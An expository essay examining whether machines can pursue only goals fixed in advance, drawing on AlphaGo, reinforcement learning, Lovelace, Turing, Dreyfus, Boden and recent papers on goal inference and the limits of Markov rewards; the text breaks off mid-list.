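# Whether computers are limited by goals fixed in advance, and what AlphaGo and later systems show

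## What can be fixed in advance in a machine that pursues goals

A long-standing argument holds that a computer can pursue only goals its makers set in advance, whereas people discover what they want as they go along and sometimes redefine the problem. The usual test case has become AlphaGo, a program DeepMind built to play the board game Go. In March 2016 it beat Lee Sedol, a South Korean professional with 18 world titles, and during the match it played a move that experts thought no human would play. But people had chosen the game for AlphaGo and defined what counted as winning.

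Each side of the argument can cite one of these facts, but the facts are compatible because "its goals were fixed in advance" can mean several things, some true of AlphaGo and some false. Distinguishing these meanings requires some knowledge of Go and a few terms.

### Go and the learning loop

In Go, two players, Black and White, take turns placing stones on the 361 intersections of a 19 × 19 grid. Stones don't move once placed, but a connected group comes off the board when the opponent has filled every empty point next to it. A player may pass, and may not recreate an earlier position. The game ends when both players pass in succession. Under Chinese rules, players score the points their stones occupy or surround, White gets a few extra points (the komi) for moving second, and the higher score wins. No program can win by checking every possibility, because there are about 250 possible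 moves from a given position and $10^{170}$ legal positions, compared with $10^{80}$ atoms in the known universe (Halina 2021, *Insightful artificial intelligence*).

AlphaGo learned partly by reinforcement learning, in which a program improves by trial and error. The learning program, or agent, is in some state (a board position), takes an action (a move), and receives a new state and a number called the reward. The reward function is the rule that determines this number. It is a success criterion, a rule for what counts as doing well, in a form that a learning system can use. The agent's policy is its rule for choosing actions, often given as a probability for each possible action. Its value estimate for a state is a prediction of how well things will end from there, in the simplest case the expected sum of future rewards.

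Noughts and crosses is small enough to show the loop at work. Suppose a program plays crosses against a fallible opponent and keeps a table with one number for every position: 1 if it has three in a row, 0 if it has lost or drawn, and 0.5 for everything else, as a first guess at its chance of winning. Most of the time it makes the move that leads to the highest number, and occasionally it tries another at random. After each ordinary move it shifts the number for the earlier position $s$ a little towards the number for the later position $s'$:

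$$V(s) \leftarrow V(s) + \alpha\,[V(s') - V(s)]$$

With $\alpha = 0.1$, the number for a position that leads straight to a win rises from 0.5 to 0.55. When a later game passes through the position before that one, its number rises from 0.5 to 0.505. Over thousands of games, wins raise the numbers of earlier and earlier positions in the table. A position with two open threats, of which the opponent can block only one, gets a number close to 1, and the program starts choosing moves that lead to such positions. The double threat is an intermediate goal, a state sought because it helps to reach something else. Nobody wrote this goal into the program, which learned it from a reward for three in a row.

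Designers usually leave intermediate goals out of the reward function on purpose. A chess program rewarded for capturing pieces might learn to capture pieces and lose the game.

Researchers who use this vocabulary count the calculation of reward as part of the environment, outside the agent, even when both run on the same machine, because the reward defines the task and the agent must not be able to alter it at will. Describing a system in these terms therefore assumes that it can't change its own success criterion, so the description isn't evidence for the old argument that computers are limited by goals fixed in advance.

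### Five things a designer can fix

The program and its learning rule can be fixed in advance. For AlphaGo, these include the layout of its neural networks, the search procedure and the formula by which training adjusts the networks. Fixing them still leaves the system's behaviour largely undetermined. Boden (2009), in *Computer Models of Creativity*, grants that a computer can do only what its program enables it to do, but adds that programs would have no bugs if programmers could tell them explicitly what to do. She cites Arthur Samuel's checkers program from the 1950s, which learned to beat Samuel.

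AlphaGo's success criterion was to win under Chinese rules with a komi of 7.5 points, by any margin. A success criterion differs from a training objective, which is the quantity that a learning procedure increases or decreases as it adjusts a system. One stage of AlphaGo's training rewarded correct predictions of human experts' moves, and a later stage rewarded wins.

The rules of the domain and the way the system represents it can also be fixed in advance. AlphaGo received each position as a stack of 48 grids, 19 × 19 each, that marked features such as the colour of a stone or the number of empty points beside it. Halina notes that nothing outside this input exists for AlphaGo, and she points to variants of Go that human players can typically adapt to but AlphaGo could not play successfully. Tibetan Go awards extra points to a player who holds all four corners. In the Korean variant bangneki,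 the loser pays a fixed stake for every ten points of the margin. Halina uses these cases to show how narrow AlphaGo's model of the world is, but both variants keep the same board and stones and change only how the result counts. AlphaGo would fail at them because its value estimates are based on the old success criterion. It would also fail on a 21 × 21 board, because its networks have no inputs for the additional intersections.

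The criterion and the representation may be harder to separate than this suggests. In *Goals and the Structure of Experience*, Amir, Tiomkin and Langdon (2025) observe that a task designer typically specifies both beforehand. For chess, the designer supplies the positions of the pieces, whose turn it is and whether the king or rook has moved (which affects whether castling is legal), along with a reward of 1, −1 or 0. They propose that in living creatures, goals and representations instead arise together. This is a theory with illustrations, not an experimental result. Someone crossing a busy road has to notice the crossing and the pedestrian signal, but when hailing a taxi, the same person has to notice which vehicles are taxis and which of those are free. If they are right, taking up a new goal also means changing which differences matter. That is a large part of problem framing, which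 involves deciding what the problem is, what terms to state it in and what would count as a solution. A system with a fixed representation could not take up most new goals even if something pushed it towards them.

A designer can also fix the tasks and opponents. DeepMind trained AlphaGo on 28.4 million positions from 160,000 games between strong human players, and then through 30 million games against earlier versions of itself. Training produced these later opponents, so nobody picked them one by one, but the task was always a game of Go. DeepMind's later program AlphaZero can learn chess, shogi or Go with one algorithm, but people choose the game and train the program afresh for each one.

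Of the things that can be fixed in advance, designers of learning systems most often leave the intermediate goals open. AlphaGo's were only partly open, because it picked up habits from the human games it trained on. AlphaZero had no human games to copy and began with random play.

The table runs a thermostat, AlphaZero at chess and an imaginary hospital pharmacist through all five.

| | Thermostat | AlphaZero at chess | Pharmacist at work |
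|---|---|---|---|
| Program and learning rule | The maker fixes the circuit, which learns nothing | Programmers fix the learning rule; training changes the network | Inheritance and schooling shape how she learns; nobody wrote the program |
| Success criterion | The householder picks a temperature | Programmers define win, draw and loss | The employer states one; she can dispute it or resign |
| Rules and representation | One number, the temperature of the room | An 8 × 8 board and the rules of chess | Law and paperwork constrain her; she can propose a new form |
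| Tasks and opponents | One room | Chess against itself; people chose chess | The shift brings most of them; she notices others |
| Intermediate goals | None | Training produces them | Mostly her own |

A claim that a machine's goal is fixed "in advance" needs to specify when it was fixed and by whom. For example, a thermostat's maker leaves the target temperature open, and the householder may change it every evening, but the thermostat never changes it itself. A user's prompt to a chatbot plays much the same role as the dial.

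Chess programs differ in how much people fix in advance. Deep Blue, which beat Garry Kasparov in 1997, had the same success criterion as AlphaZero. But it relied on the specialised knowledge of grandmasters, so people had supplied much more of the judgement about what to aim for on the way to a win.

The pharmacist also starts with much fixed for her. Suppose her manager asks for a shorter queue, and she notices that half the people in it have come back because they cannot read their labels. She redesigns the label. She has kept the manager's criterion but turned a staffing problem into a problem about wording, which is problem framing. If she then begins to campaign for legible labels in hospitals where she has no queue to shorten, she has changed the criterion itself. Every row of the table was filled in when she started, and she differs from AlphaZero in how many of them she can change.

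### Working out a goal and adopting one

People can easily mistake *goal inference* in a machine for *goal formation*. Goal inference is working out a goal that someone else has fixed but not stated. Goal formation is adopting a goal that none of the designers, the prompt or the environment specified.

A current benchmark shows how easily inferring a goal can be confused with setting one. *ARC-AGI-3* (2026) presents interactive, turn-based environments, similar to small video games, in which nobody tells the agent the objective. It lists "goal-setting" as an ability and defines it as identifying interesting or desirable future states without explicit instructions. *OPINE-World* (2026), which describes a system for these environments, defines them formally, with a reward function and a goal that exist from the start. The agent isn't told either of these, what its actions mean, or the laws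 by which the environment changes. The system explores, builds a model, plans towards what it takes the goal to be, and treats a failed plan as a counterexample to its model. Its developers reported a score of 78.40 per cent in July 2026, second on the benchmark's community leaderboard. This is a strong result in goal inference, but each level's designer had settled the goal beforehand, so the system's guess about it could be right or wrong. A goal that someone forms can be foolish or harmful, but it can't be an incorrect guess, because there is no existing answer to compare it with.

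Goal inference need not be limited to a fixed list of goals. *Software Agents with Concerns of their Own* (2015) notes that in much of the research on goal recognition, the researcher supplies the possible goals and the program picks from them. People often have no such list. *Infinite Ends from Finite Samples* (2024) asks how someone who sees a person crouching behind a tree comes up with the possibilities that the person might be hiding from somebody or spying on them. Its model generates candidate goals from cues in what the person has done so far and keeps those that would make sense of the actions. A typology in the *Proceedings of the 2nd Workshop on Advancing Artificial Intelligence* (2026) holds that reasoning about other minds draws its hypotheses from goals already known, and contrasts this with imagining possible worlds to support open-ended exploration. Only the exploration comes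 close to goal formation, and a creature can explore without forming a new goal.

*Software Agents with Concerns of their Own* reports that the major principle in research on goal formation is that an agent adopts a new goal only if it believes the goal will serve goals it already has. Taken strictly, this makes every adopted goal an intermediate one, for people as much as for programs, so the pharmacist's campaign must trace back to something she already cared about. In another account from this research, agents form goals by weighing actual or imagined situations against their drives, but the drives themselves are given. On these theories, nobody can produce a goal out of nothing, so requiring a machine to do so is asking too much. A fairer test is whether an agent keeps a new goal after it stops serving the old one. The noughts-and-crosses program would fail this test. If the rules changed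 so that double threats no longer won, and training continued, the numbers for double threats in its table would fall.

### Boden's three kinds of creativity

There is also a literature on changing the terms of a problem, mostly under the heading of creativity. The philosopher and cognitive scientist Margaret Boden supplied its standard vocabulary. She defines creativity as the ability to produce ideas that are novel and valuable, though they need only be new to whoever produces them. The double threat meets that test of novelty, even though schoolchildren already know it.

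*Combinational* creativity joins familiar ideas in an unfamiliar way, as when William Harvey described the heart as a pump. *Exploratory* creativity works inside a conceptual space, a style of thinking with its own largely unspoken rules. Boden's essay for the National Humanities Center, *Can computer models help us to understand human creativity?* (2010), gives the example of a street artist who finds that her way of sketching can capture how a head is held better than she had managed before. *Transformational* creativity changes or drops one of the rules that define the space, so that previously impossible ideas become possible. The assumption that organic molecules are strings of carbon atoms ruled out a ring structure for benzene. Friedrich von Kekulé proposed that the string closes into a ring, and chemists spent many years exploring the new possibilities.

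Boden concedes that there is no sharp line between exploring and transforming. Any rule change, however trivial, permits something that was impossible before, and someone has to judge whether the change is superficial or fundamental.

AlphaGo is a borderline case. Halina argues that it was transformational because it upended professional players' way of thinking about Go. This argument relies on Boden's description of a conceptual space as a way of thinking that a social group knows and values. That seems right about the players. But if the space is the set of legal games of Go, AlphaGo changed none of its rules and only explored parts that people had neglected. Both descriptions are accurate, but AlphaGo is transformational only under the first.

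Boden describes evolutionary art programs that randomly change the rules by which they draw. She calls this relatively easy, and the hard part is choosing which results to keep. When she wrote in 2010, a person usually made that choice, except in scientific fields where people could state the criterion clearly enough for a program to apply it. In both cases, the program could change its own rules, but people supplied the criterion for success.

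The computer scientist Alan Bundy, in a comment on Boden's essay, developed the point with an example from rugby. A team that invents a tactic explores the game, and the board that amends the rules transforms it. But the board is also exploring a higher-level space of possible rule changes, shaped by concerns like safety and appeal to spectators. When a computer transforms a space, Bundy wrote, a human programmer has invariably built that higher level and so has done the tough part. His argument applies to people too, since the rugby board did not invent the wish to keep players from injury. As a solution, he suggested a space that contains its own rules of change, so that exploring it could also alter it.

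## The argument that machines only pursue objectives given to them

Bundy's complaint that a programmer has always done the hard part beforehand is older than the electronic computer. In 1843 the English mathematician Ada Lovelace published notes on the Analytical Engine, a mechanical general-purpose calculator that Charles Babbage had designed but never built. She wrote that the engine "has no pretensions whatever to originate anything", to guard readers against exaggerated ideas of its powers. In her view, it could do whatever people knew how to order it to do and could follow mathematical analysis, but it could not anticipate any mathematical truth.

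Lovelace still expected the Analytical Engine to produce new results. It could solve a formula that no one had worked out, so long as people knew the series of operations. It could also switch to a different process when a condition they had specified arose. She even imagined inventing arbitrary laws for a series and having the engine calculate numbers that nobody would otherwise have thought to obtain, though she doubted that this would be more than a philosophical amusement. In all these cases a person supplies the task and the method.

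### Turing on surprise and learning

The mathematician Alan Turing (1950) thought Lovelace had reported her evidence fairly, since nothing she knew about machines suggested they could originate anything. But the Analytical Engine was a universal computer, so with enough storage and speed it could mimic any other digital machine. If any digital machine ever originates something, her engine could have done so too with the right program. Her objection therefore needs an argument about every possible program, and she had seen only a few.

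Turing then took up a variant of the objection, that a machine can never take us by surprise. He replied that machines often surprised him because he didn't calculate carefully enough to know what they would do. People who deny this, he argued, assume that a mind that knows a fact also knows all its consequences, which no mind does. He had put a small program on the computer at Manchester that answered any sixteen-figure number with another within two seconds, and he defied anyone to learn enough from its answers to predict the reply to an untried number. This refutes the claim about surprise but doesn't address the question of goals, because surprise depends on what the observer can work out, and the Manchester program wasn't pursuing anything.

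Turing's better answer was based on learning. He proposed writing a program that simulates a child's mind and then educating it, partly through signals of reward and punishment, as in reinforcement learning. This seemed paradoxical, he noted, because a machine's rules of operation should describe how it will react whatever happens to it, and so should not change. He answered that the basic rules stay constant while learning changes other rules, which have "only an ephemeral validity". He compared this to the Constitution of the United States, presumably because ordinary laws are passed and repealed under it.

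Turing thought it strange to say that a learning machine could do only what people knew how to order, because its teacher would often know very little about what was going on inside it. The machine might even produce some of its own rules of reasoning, such as dropping a method once another has proved quicker. Yet he described the learning as a search for behaviour that "will satisfy the teacher (or some other criterion)". The teacher therefore still decides what counts as good behaviour, even though the machine finds its own way to achieve it. Anyone defending Lovelace's view after Turing has to argue about this criterion for success.

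### Watanabe's values and objectives

Hubert Dreyfus argued that machines only pursue objectives given to them. He was teaching philosophy at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) in the early 1960s when his students told him that computers had made his courses on knowledge and perception obsolete. According to Brey's *Hubert Dreyfus* (2001), the RAND Corporation hired him to evaluate its research on artificial intelligence and released his hostile report in 1965 over the objections of Allen Newell and Herbert Simon, who led the research.

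Dreyfus (1972) bases his argument about goals in *What Computers Can't Do* on the claim that people notice what matters in a situation because their purposes have already organised it for them. He uses an example from the philosopher Charles Taylor, in which a man who bets on horses reads in the obituaries that a jockey's mother has died. The man knows that the jockey takes things hard, so this time he bets against what past results suggest. A machine would retrieve the death along with its other facts about the jockey, such as a second cousin's election as dogcatcher, and would have to check the consequences of each before deciding whether it mattered.

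Dreyfus argues in his ninth chapter that an obvious remedy, giving the machine purposes too, would fail. To do this, a programmer could write a list of objectives with their priorities, known as a utility function, and load it together with the facts.

He starts from Satosi Watanabe, a pattern recognition scientist who had written that "a man has values while a machine has objectives". In Watanabe's view, a robot evaluates things by a table or a specific criterion, while people derive their objectives from a looser system of values and don't treat those objectives as final. Watanabe held that a machine can pursue an objective once somebody has set it, just as a person can, but can never get at the source from which the objective came.

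Watanabe thought that intelligence depended on value judgements. Any body of evidence fits infinitely many hypotheses, and people narrow them down with vague ideals such as simplicity or elegance. Even seeing two things as similar takes a judgement of importance. For example, two plums and a lawnmower can make up eight different groups, including the empty one. If each group counts as a property that its members share, the two plums share two properties, because they appear together in the pair of plums and in the full set. Either plum also shares two properties with the lawnmower. By this count any two objects are equally alike, so anyone who finds the plums more alike must be treating some properties as more important than others.

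Dreyfus agreed with Watanabe's conclusion but thought Watanabe had not explained it. If values are just vaguer than objectives, a programmer can represent an objective as a point on a scale and a value as a region. Dreyfus blamed the word "values" because it implies that importance is another property of an object, like hardness or colour, and a programmer can always add a property to a list. He thought our interests belong to the structure of experience and not to the objects in it, much as a strong chess player sees a board already divided into areas of attraction and danger.

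He concluded that a program's table of objectives has to be specific beforehand, whereas people make their concerns only as specific as the situation demands. He also argued that a program has to consult its table at set intervals to measure its progress, while a person's concern guides what she notices at every moment. The point about consulting a table fits the programs of the 1960s better than later ones. For example, training on wins, draws and losses shaped how AlphaZero's network responded to every position, including which moves it considered first.

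### Needs that become definite when something meets them

To explain how a vague concern becomes specific, Dreyfus drew on the philosopher Samuel Todes. Someone who has a need doesn't at first know what she needs. She is restless, and she tries things until one of them relieves the restlessness. She has no criterion for judging them in advance, and learns which one was right only when it relieves her. Afterwards it seems to her that she needed this thing all along, which hides the fact that her need was indeterminate until something met it. Todes called the first satisfaction of any need a creative discovery.

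Dreyfus gives the example of a man who falls in love with a particular woman. Before he fell in love, she was not what he needed. Once he finds the relationship gratifying, he becomes someone who needs that particular relationship, and he now has to see himself as having lacked it before. According to Dreyfus, the man has made a general need more specific, rather than discovering a value he was born with or adopting one arbitrarily.

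Dreyfus then extended the point from what people want to the concepts they think with. Thomas Kuhn had argued in *The Structure of Scientific Revolutions* (1962) that scientists work from paradigms, which are accepted examples of good research, and that a change of paradigm alters what counts as a fact. For example, chemists who spoke of oxygen were doing more than renaming what their predecessors had called dephlogisticated air. During such a change, scientists cannot settle the dispute by appealing to neutral data, because the data change too. Dreyfus concluded that nobody could explain a change of this kind as the work of a mind that sorts through stored data with a specific end in view.

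In an endnote, Dreyfus made a similar argument about art. The AI researcher Marvin Minsky had written that a problem-solving program needs, at a minimum, some way to recognise a satisfactory solution. But Newell, Simon and J. C. Shaw had observed that part of the task in creative work is to define the problem and what would count as solving it. Dreyfus wrote that artists invent both the problem and the solution as they work, and that critics later derive their standards from the artists' success.

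### The argument in steps

Put in order, the argument runs like this:

1. A digital computer runs a fixed program and passes from one determinate state to another.
2. So whatever it pursues must be present in it as a specific criterion that somebody supplied beforehand.
3. People have no such criterion. Their needs are indeterminate until something satisfies them, and the experience can change both what they want and the terms in which they see a problem.
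4. No criterion supplied beforehand can do the work of an indeterminate need.
5. So a digital computer can pursue only objectives given to it, and cannot discover what it wants or redefine a problem as people do.

Dreyfus didn't number his steps. In a 1974 exchange of letters in The New York Review of Books, he denied having offered a proof that intelligent machines were impossible. The philosopher Bernard Williams, who had reviewed the book, apologised for missing this but found it very unclear how much Dreyfus was trying to show. Dreyfus had, after all, written that there were reasons "in principle" why artificial intelligence could never be complete. Even if he offered no proof, each step has to lend some support to the next.

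### Whether a fixed program entails a fixed goal

A program can come to pursue a goal that nobody gave it, as a toy example shows. Suppose a program chooses which of ten pieces of music to play. Each piece has a number, which starts at 0.5. The program always plays a piece with the highest number and breaks ties with a physical source of random numbers. After playing a piece, it moves that piece's number a tenth of the way towards 1. The first piece it plays therefore goes up to 0.55, and the program plays only that piece from then on. If it can also search for missing files, it will look for that piece when someone deletes it. The program itself hasn't changed, but nobody specified that piece, and nothing in the program favoured it over the others before the first random draw.

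A critic can reply that the programmer fixed the rule by which the program acquires a favourite, and can say the same about any rule that chooses that rule. That's true, but the complaint is now about fixed rules, and it may apply to people as well. Turing distinguished rules of conduct, such as stopping at red lights, from laws of behaviour, by which he meant laws of nature as they apply to a human body. Nobody can write a complete set of rules of conduct for a person, but complete laws of behaviour may still exist, and no amount of searching could show that they don't. If they do, a person's taste in music also results from a fixed rule.

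Dreyfus accepts part of this. He allows that the nervous system, considered as a physical object, may be describable as a function from inputs to outputs. In a note on Gestalt psychology, he accepts that a computer could simulate the brain's field effects by solving the equations for the forces involved. He distinguishes this indirect simulation from programming intelligent behaviour directly. But a digital computer running the simulation would still pass from one determinate state to another, so determinate states can't by themselves rule out the kind of needs Todes describes. The argument therefore seems to apply only to programs that store their aims as explicit lists.

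In *The Artificial Intelligence of Hubert L. Dreyfus* (1968), Seymour Papert, an AI researcher at MIT, had already attacked the appeal to determinacy. His memo answered papers that Dreyfus had published in 1965 and 1967. It predates the book by four years, so it doesn't address the account of needs or the example of love. In one of the papers, Dreyfus had asked how a determinate process could give rise to experienced indeterminacy. Papert replied that one could equally well ask how small neural activity gives rise to an experience of largeness or blueness. He thought the contrast between determinate computers and indeterminate people rested on a pun, since an x can be determinate as a symbol while the number it stands for remains open.

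Papert's point about x also applies to the music program. When its ten numbers are equal, the program is in a determinate state but has no favourite. Papert also complained that Dreyfus took the failure of one algorithm, or his own inability to imagine another, as a sign that no algorithm would work, and that Dreyfus judged all digital computers by the "puny machines" of their first decade. Dreyfus's later endnote about the artist is open to the complaint about imagination, because it ends by saying that it is impossible to imagine how a program could solve a problem creatively.

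Papert declined to discuss whether computers experience indeterminacy, which he considered irrelevant to what engineers could build. Dreyfus could fall back on an argument about experience. If gratification must be felt, the music program has no needs and his conclusion may stand. But it would then be a conclusion about consciousness, and observing what a machine pursues could not support or weaken it.

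### Whether people start from inherited drives

The psychologist N. S. Sutherland wrote in 1968 that genes build drives or goals into the human brain, including hunger, thirst, sex and the avoidance of pain. He called these drives parochial because one could imagine an intelligent system without any of them. His description also suggests an objection to Dreyfus, that people begin with goals they did not choose.

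Dreyfus argues that people inherit something more general than a table of needs, and that living makes it specific. He concedes that children begin with certain fixed responses, since learning could not otherwise start. But he says they outgrow or override these until the meaning of the situation controls any that remain. He thinks culture can change even instinctual needs. With Christianity, on his account, a kind of love became possible that had not been possible in Greece, and heroism came under suspicion as a sign of pride.

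This works against the idea that people are born with a fixed list of what each thing is worth to them. No newborn wants to become a nun, and people have starved themselves for a cause. But it is a much weaker way to separate people from machines. A general need still excludes a great deal. A hungry child may come to need rice or bread, but no upbringing will make gravel satisfy her. More importantly, if a child can start with fixed responses and develop open-ended concerns, then starting with fixed responses does not entail staying limited to them. Dreyfus saw this implication and asked whether computers could behave like children and bootstrap their way to intelligence. He answered that the question went beyond the psychology and computing of his time. He suspected that learning already requires the abilities of a mature mind, and cited Jean Piaget's studies of children in support. That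 is a reason to doubt that child machines would work, but it does not establish the "cannot" in step 5.

Williams asked how Dreyfus's argument applied to simpler organisms, since most of it concerns the shared cultural world of human beings. Dreyfus mentions the stickleback, a fish for which a red spot always means mating time. A stickleback inherits its goals, and nobody thinks they belong to someone else. If Dreyfus is right about computers, they may be in the same position, which is a weaker conclusion than people usually draw from him.

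### Gratification, reward and revolutions

Step 4 is stronger, at least when applied to existing systems. Gratification in Todes's sense resembles the reward in reinforcement learning, in that both arrive after the act and neither the person nor the program knows beforehand what will bring them. But the noughts-and-crosses program earned the same reward for three in a row from its first day to its last, and only its estimates of how to get there changed. The man in love has a new standard, and other relationships that might once have satisfied him no longer would. People differ in this way from a system like AlphaGo.

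But this difference exists because the engineers chose to keep the reward constant. A programmer can also write a program in which each satisfaction changes what will satisfy it next, and the music program is a crude example. It falls short of Dreyfus's description mainly because its favourite is arbitrary, whereas he says that a new significance is neither simply discovered nor arbitrarily chosen. A closer match would start with an unease that only certain things relieve, and the relief would then change the unease. Nothing about digital machines prevents someone from writing such a program. A sceptic could still describe it as maximising some fixed quantity, but one can describe any behaviour that way, including the lover's.

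The appeal to Kuhn raises a separate difficulty about the terms in which a system represents its problem. Dreyfus was thinking of programs such as EPAM, Edward Feigenbaum's model of learning, which sorted each item through a tree of tests. EPAM could not remove a test once it had added it to the tree, even if the test turned out to distinguish very little. A program like that will never have a conceptual revolution, but this limit comes from the way EPAM's tree was designed. Training a neural network can change all its layers, including those that respond directly to the input, although the designers still fix the input format.

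Scientists may also keep some standards through a revolution. Kuhn later listed accuracy, consistency, scope, simplicity and fruitfulness as values that rival camps share but weigh differently. If that is right, some criteria, including the simplicity that Watanabe mentioned, remain even in the clearest cases of people changing the terms of a problem.

### Later versions

Sean Dorrance Kelly, a philosopher at Harvard, argues in MIT Technology Review's *A philosopher argues that an AI can’t be an artist* (2019) that to be creative, an artist must make something new that a community accepts as good. Novelty alone isn't enough, since a toddler at the piano may hit a new sequence of notes. He opens with a concert in Vienna in March 1913, where a riot broke out during an orchestral song by Alban Berg. Kelly thinks composers of that circle not only found a new method of writing music but also changed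 what music could be. According to Futurism's *Are we substituting machine creativity for our own?*, he allows that an AI might come up with a brilliant Go strategy, but not that it could be an "autonomous creative agent". He argues that algorithms are not moral agents, and that we would not call a monkey a playwright for accidentally typing out *Othello*.

The monkey is a poor comparison for AlphaGo, which found strong moves reliably by estimating their strength. Kelly's appeal to the community has a different weakness. He says his claim is not absolute, because it depends on the norms that people allow to govern their culture, and people have attributed genius even to lifeless totems. If a community accepted a machine's work as creative, Kelly could therefore say its norms had declined. This makes his position hard to refute, but it also makes it a view about what people ought to honour,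 which doesn't limit the goals a machine could come to pursue.

Other critics base the argument on life in general rather than on culture. Andrea Roli, Johannes Jaeger and Stuart Kauffman, in *How Organisms Come to Know the World* (2022), reason from affordances, the opportunities and obstacles that things present to an agent with goals. A screwdriver turns screws, but it can also open a tin of paint or wedge a door. They argue that nobody can list all of an object's uses in advance, that algorithms therefore cannot handle them, and that only organisms can find and exploit new ones. Jaeger and other colleagues, in *Naturalizing Relevance Realization* (2024), argue that before an organism can apply any rule of inference, it must turn an ill-defined situation into a well-defined problem by picking out what is relevant. They think that every organism does this, even bacteria, and that no formal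 procedure can fully capture it. Unlike Dreyfus, they therefore have a reply to Williams about simpler organisms.

The step from "no list" to "no algorithm" is doubtful. A few rules of grammar generate sentences that nobody has listed, and a robot could find a use for a screwdriver by pushing it against whatever is nearby and keeping what works. Defenders of the argument can answer that the robot's sensors and its measure of what works limit it to uses that can be expressed in its designers' terms. That limit is real, and AlphaGo was subject to it, since it had no inputs for a larger board. But an organism's senses limit it too, and a bacterium's limit it severely. Defenders need to show that organisms go beyond the terms they start with in a way that no learning system could, and they can't show this just by pointing out that a complete list is impossible.

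*Co-Recursive Semantic Self-Extension* (Hegelich, Prenkaj and colleagues, 2026) offers a mathematical version of this argument. Five of the seven authors work for a company called GaiaLogic. The paper argues that a system's performance within a fixed purpose eventually reaches a ceiling, and that systems which derive new purposes from old ones face a similar limit. One example is Jürgen Schmidhuber's Gödel machine, a design for a program that can rewrite any part of itself once it has proved that the rewrite is useful. It can even change its utility function, but only if the new values are provably better by the old ones, so its first goals limit which changes it can make.

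Their general limit uses Kolmogorov complexity, written $K$, which is the length of the shortest program that outputs a given thing. The standard reasoning behind such limits is short. Suppose that a system starts in state $s_0$ and moves from each state to the next by a fixed rule $F$. Anyone who has $s_0$, $F$ and the number of steps $t$ can reproduce its whole history, so

$$K(\text{history up to } t) \le K(s_0) + K(F) + K(t) + c$$

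where $c$ is a constant. Since $K(t)$ grows only about as fast as the logarithm of $t$, the history contains hardly any information that was not there at the start. This applies to closed systems. A program with a camera, a user or a physical source of random numbers keeps taking in information from outside. Hegelich and colleagues also treat every physical system as fixed in the relevant sense, which would include human beings. They look for open-endedness in groups that keep a lasting external memory, and they present the idea as a design principle for artificial intelligence. If their limit holds, it gives no reason to think that people can do something computers can't.

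### What would count against each version

The versions differ in how much they expose themselves to evidence.

- Lovelace's claim, taken literally, fails as soon as a program does something that its makers did not know how to do. Samuel's checkers program did that when it learned to beat him. If "originate" asks for more, her defenders have to say what, as the Lovelace Test tries to do by asking whether the designers can explain how a machine produced its result.
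- A surprising move towards a given aim leaves Watanabe and Dreyfus untouched. Against them one would need a digital system that had no preference among several things, came to pursue one after meeting it, continued after the original reward had stopped, and began to treat other things differently as a result. The music program acquires a favourite, but nothing else in what it does changes because of it.
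- Dreyfus's use of Kuhn would be in trouble if a system restated a problem in terms that neither its makers nor its inputs had supplied, and researchers then found that they needed those terms.
- Kelly's claim about communities would suffer if musicians took up a new standard of good music from a machine without knowing where it came from. Go players learned from AlphaGo, but they knew the source, and they judged its moves by the old standard of winning. His claim that algorithms are not moral agents is beyond the reach of evidence until he says what a moral agent would do differently.
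- Against Roli, Jaeger and Kauffman, it would be enough for a robot to put an object to a use that appeared neither in its design nor in its training data. For systems trained on much of what people have written, that absence is hard to establish. If they add that the use must serve a purpose of the robot's own, they need the same evidence as Dreyfus.
- No experiment can refute an inequality about closed systems. But the claim that a fixed purpose leads to a ceiling would look doubtful if one system with one fixed purpose went on acquiring new abilities for years without levelling off.

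## What a fixed training objective does and does not determine

Engineers who train a system by reinforcement learning usually write a reward function and then leave it unchanged. To conclude that this fixes the system's goals, we must assume that a reward function can express any goal and that a system trained on one ends up pursuing what it rewards.

These assumptions are easy to miss because the word "goal" has more than one meaning. *Five Properties of Specific Curiosity You Didn't Know Curious Machines Should Have* (2022) observes that researchers use it for maximising total reward, but also for accomplishments such as grasping a spoon or getting to the refrigerator.

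### The reward hypothesis

Richard Sutton, a founder of reinforcement learning, proposed the reward hypothesis, which holds that everything we mean by goals and purposes can be well described as maximising the expected sum of a number, the reward, that an agent receives. In *Reward is enough* (2021), David Silver, who led the AlphaGo project, and his colleagues made the related proposal that intelligence and all its associated abilities can be understood as serving to maximise reward.

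If the reward hypothesis is true, human purposes also amount to maximising a number, and a person who redefines a problem is doing that just as AlphaGo does. If it is false, critics of machines can point to purposes that no reward function captures.

Abel, Dabney and colleagues (2021) found such purposes in *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward*. They imagine that Alice has a task in mind for Bob, a learning agent, and can convey it only by choosing his rewards. Her reward function must be Markov, meaning each reward depends only on the current step (the state, the action and perhaps the next state), not on anything earlier.

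In a version of their two-state example, Bob passes through a red room and then a blue room, and presses a left or a right button in each. Alice wants him to press left in one room and right in the other, and doesn't mind which way round. Bob has four policies, LL, LR, RL and RR, where the first letter is his choice in the red room. Alice accepts LR and RL. Write $r(L)$ and $r(R)$ for the rewards in the red room, and $b(L)$ and $b(R)$ for those in the blue room. If both acceptable policies are to earn the maximum total $M$, then

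$$[r(L)+b(R)] + [r(R)+b(L)] = 2M$$

Regrouping the same four numbers gives

$$[r(L)+b(L)] + [r(R)+b(R)] = 2M$$

The brackets now hold the totals for LL and RR. Neither can exceed $M$, the maximum, so both must equal it. Any reward function that makes Alice's two policies optimal therefore makes the two she rejects optimal as well.

The problem is more general than this example. *On the Limitations of Markovian Rewards* (2024) points out that under a Markov reward, any policy that mixes the actions of two optimal policies is also optimal. Such a reward cannot express "always go in the same direction", because going north in one place and east in another mixes two acceptable policies and would also count as optimal. It also cannot make playing rock, paper and scissors with equal probability the only optimal policy.

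Abel and colleagues also estimated how often a task has no suitable reward function. They sampled 200 random tasks at a time in tiny environments, typically with four states and three actions. In nearly all cases, some of the tasks had no suitable reward function, and the share without one grew as the acceptable policies became less alike. They warn that such trends may be specific to these environments.

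This supports Dreyfus less than it seems to, because Alice's purpose is definite. If Bob's state in the blue room includes a record of the button he pressed in the red one, Alice can give him a reward of 1 for pressing the other button, which removes the difficulty. She can still fix that criterion in advance, but it has to depend on what Bob did earlier as well as what he does now. Abel and colleagues set aside rewards that depend on the whole history, partly because the number of possible histories grows so quickly with their length that learning from such rewards may be impractical.

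### What preferences have to be like

Bowling, Martin and colleagues (2022), in *Settling the Reward Hypothesis*, worked out exactly which goals a Markov reward can express. They treat a goal as a set of preferences between histories, which are sequences of observations and actions, or between lotteries over histories. A reward function can represent these preferences if and only if they meet five conditions:

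- *Completeness*: for any two options, one is at least as good as the other. Indifference is allowed, but having no view is not.
- *Transitivity*: anyone who prefers A to B and B to C also prefers A to C.
- *Independence*: someone who prefers an apple to a banana also prefers a coin flip between apple and chocolate to the same flip between banana and chocolate.
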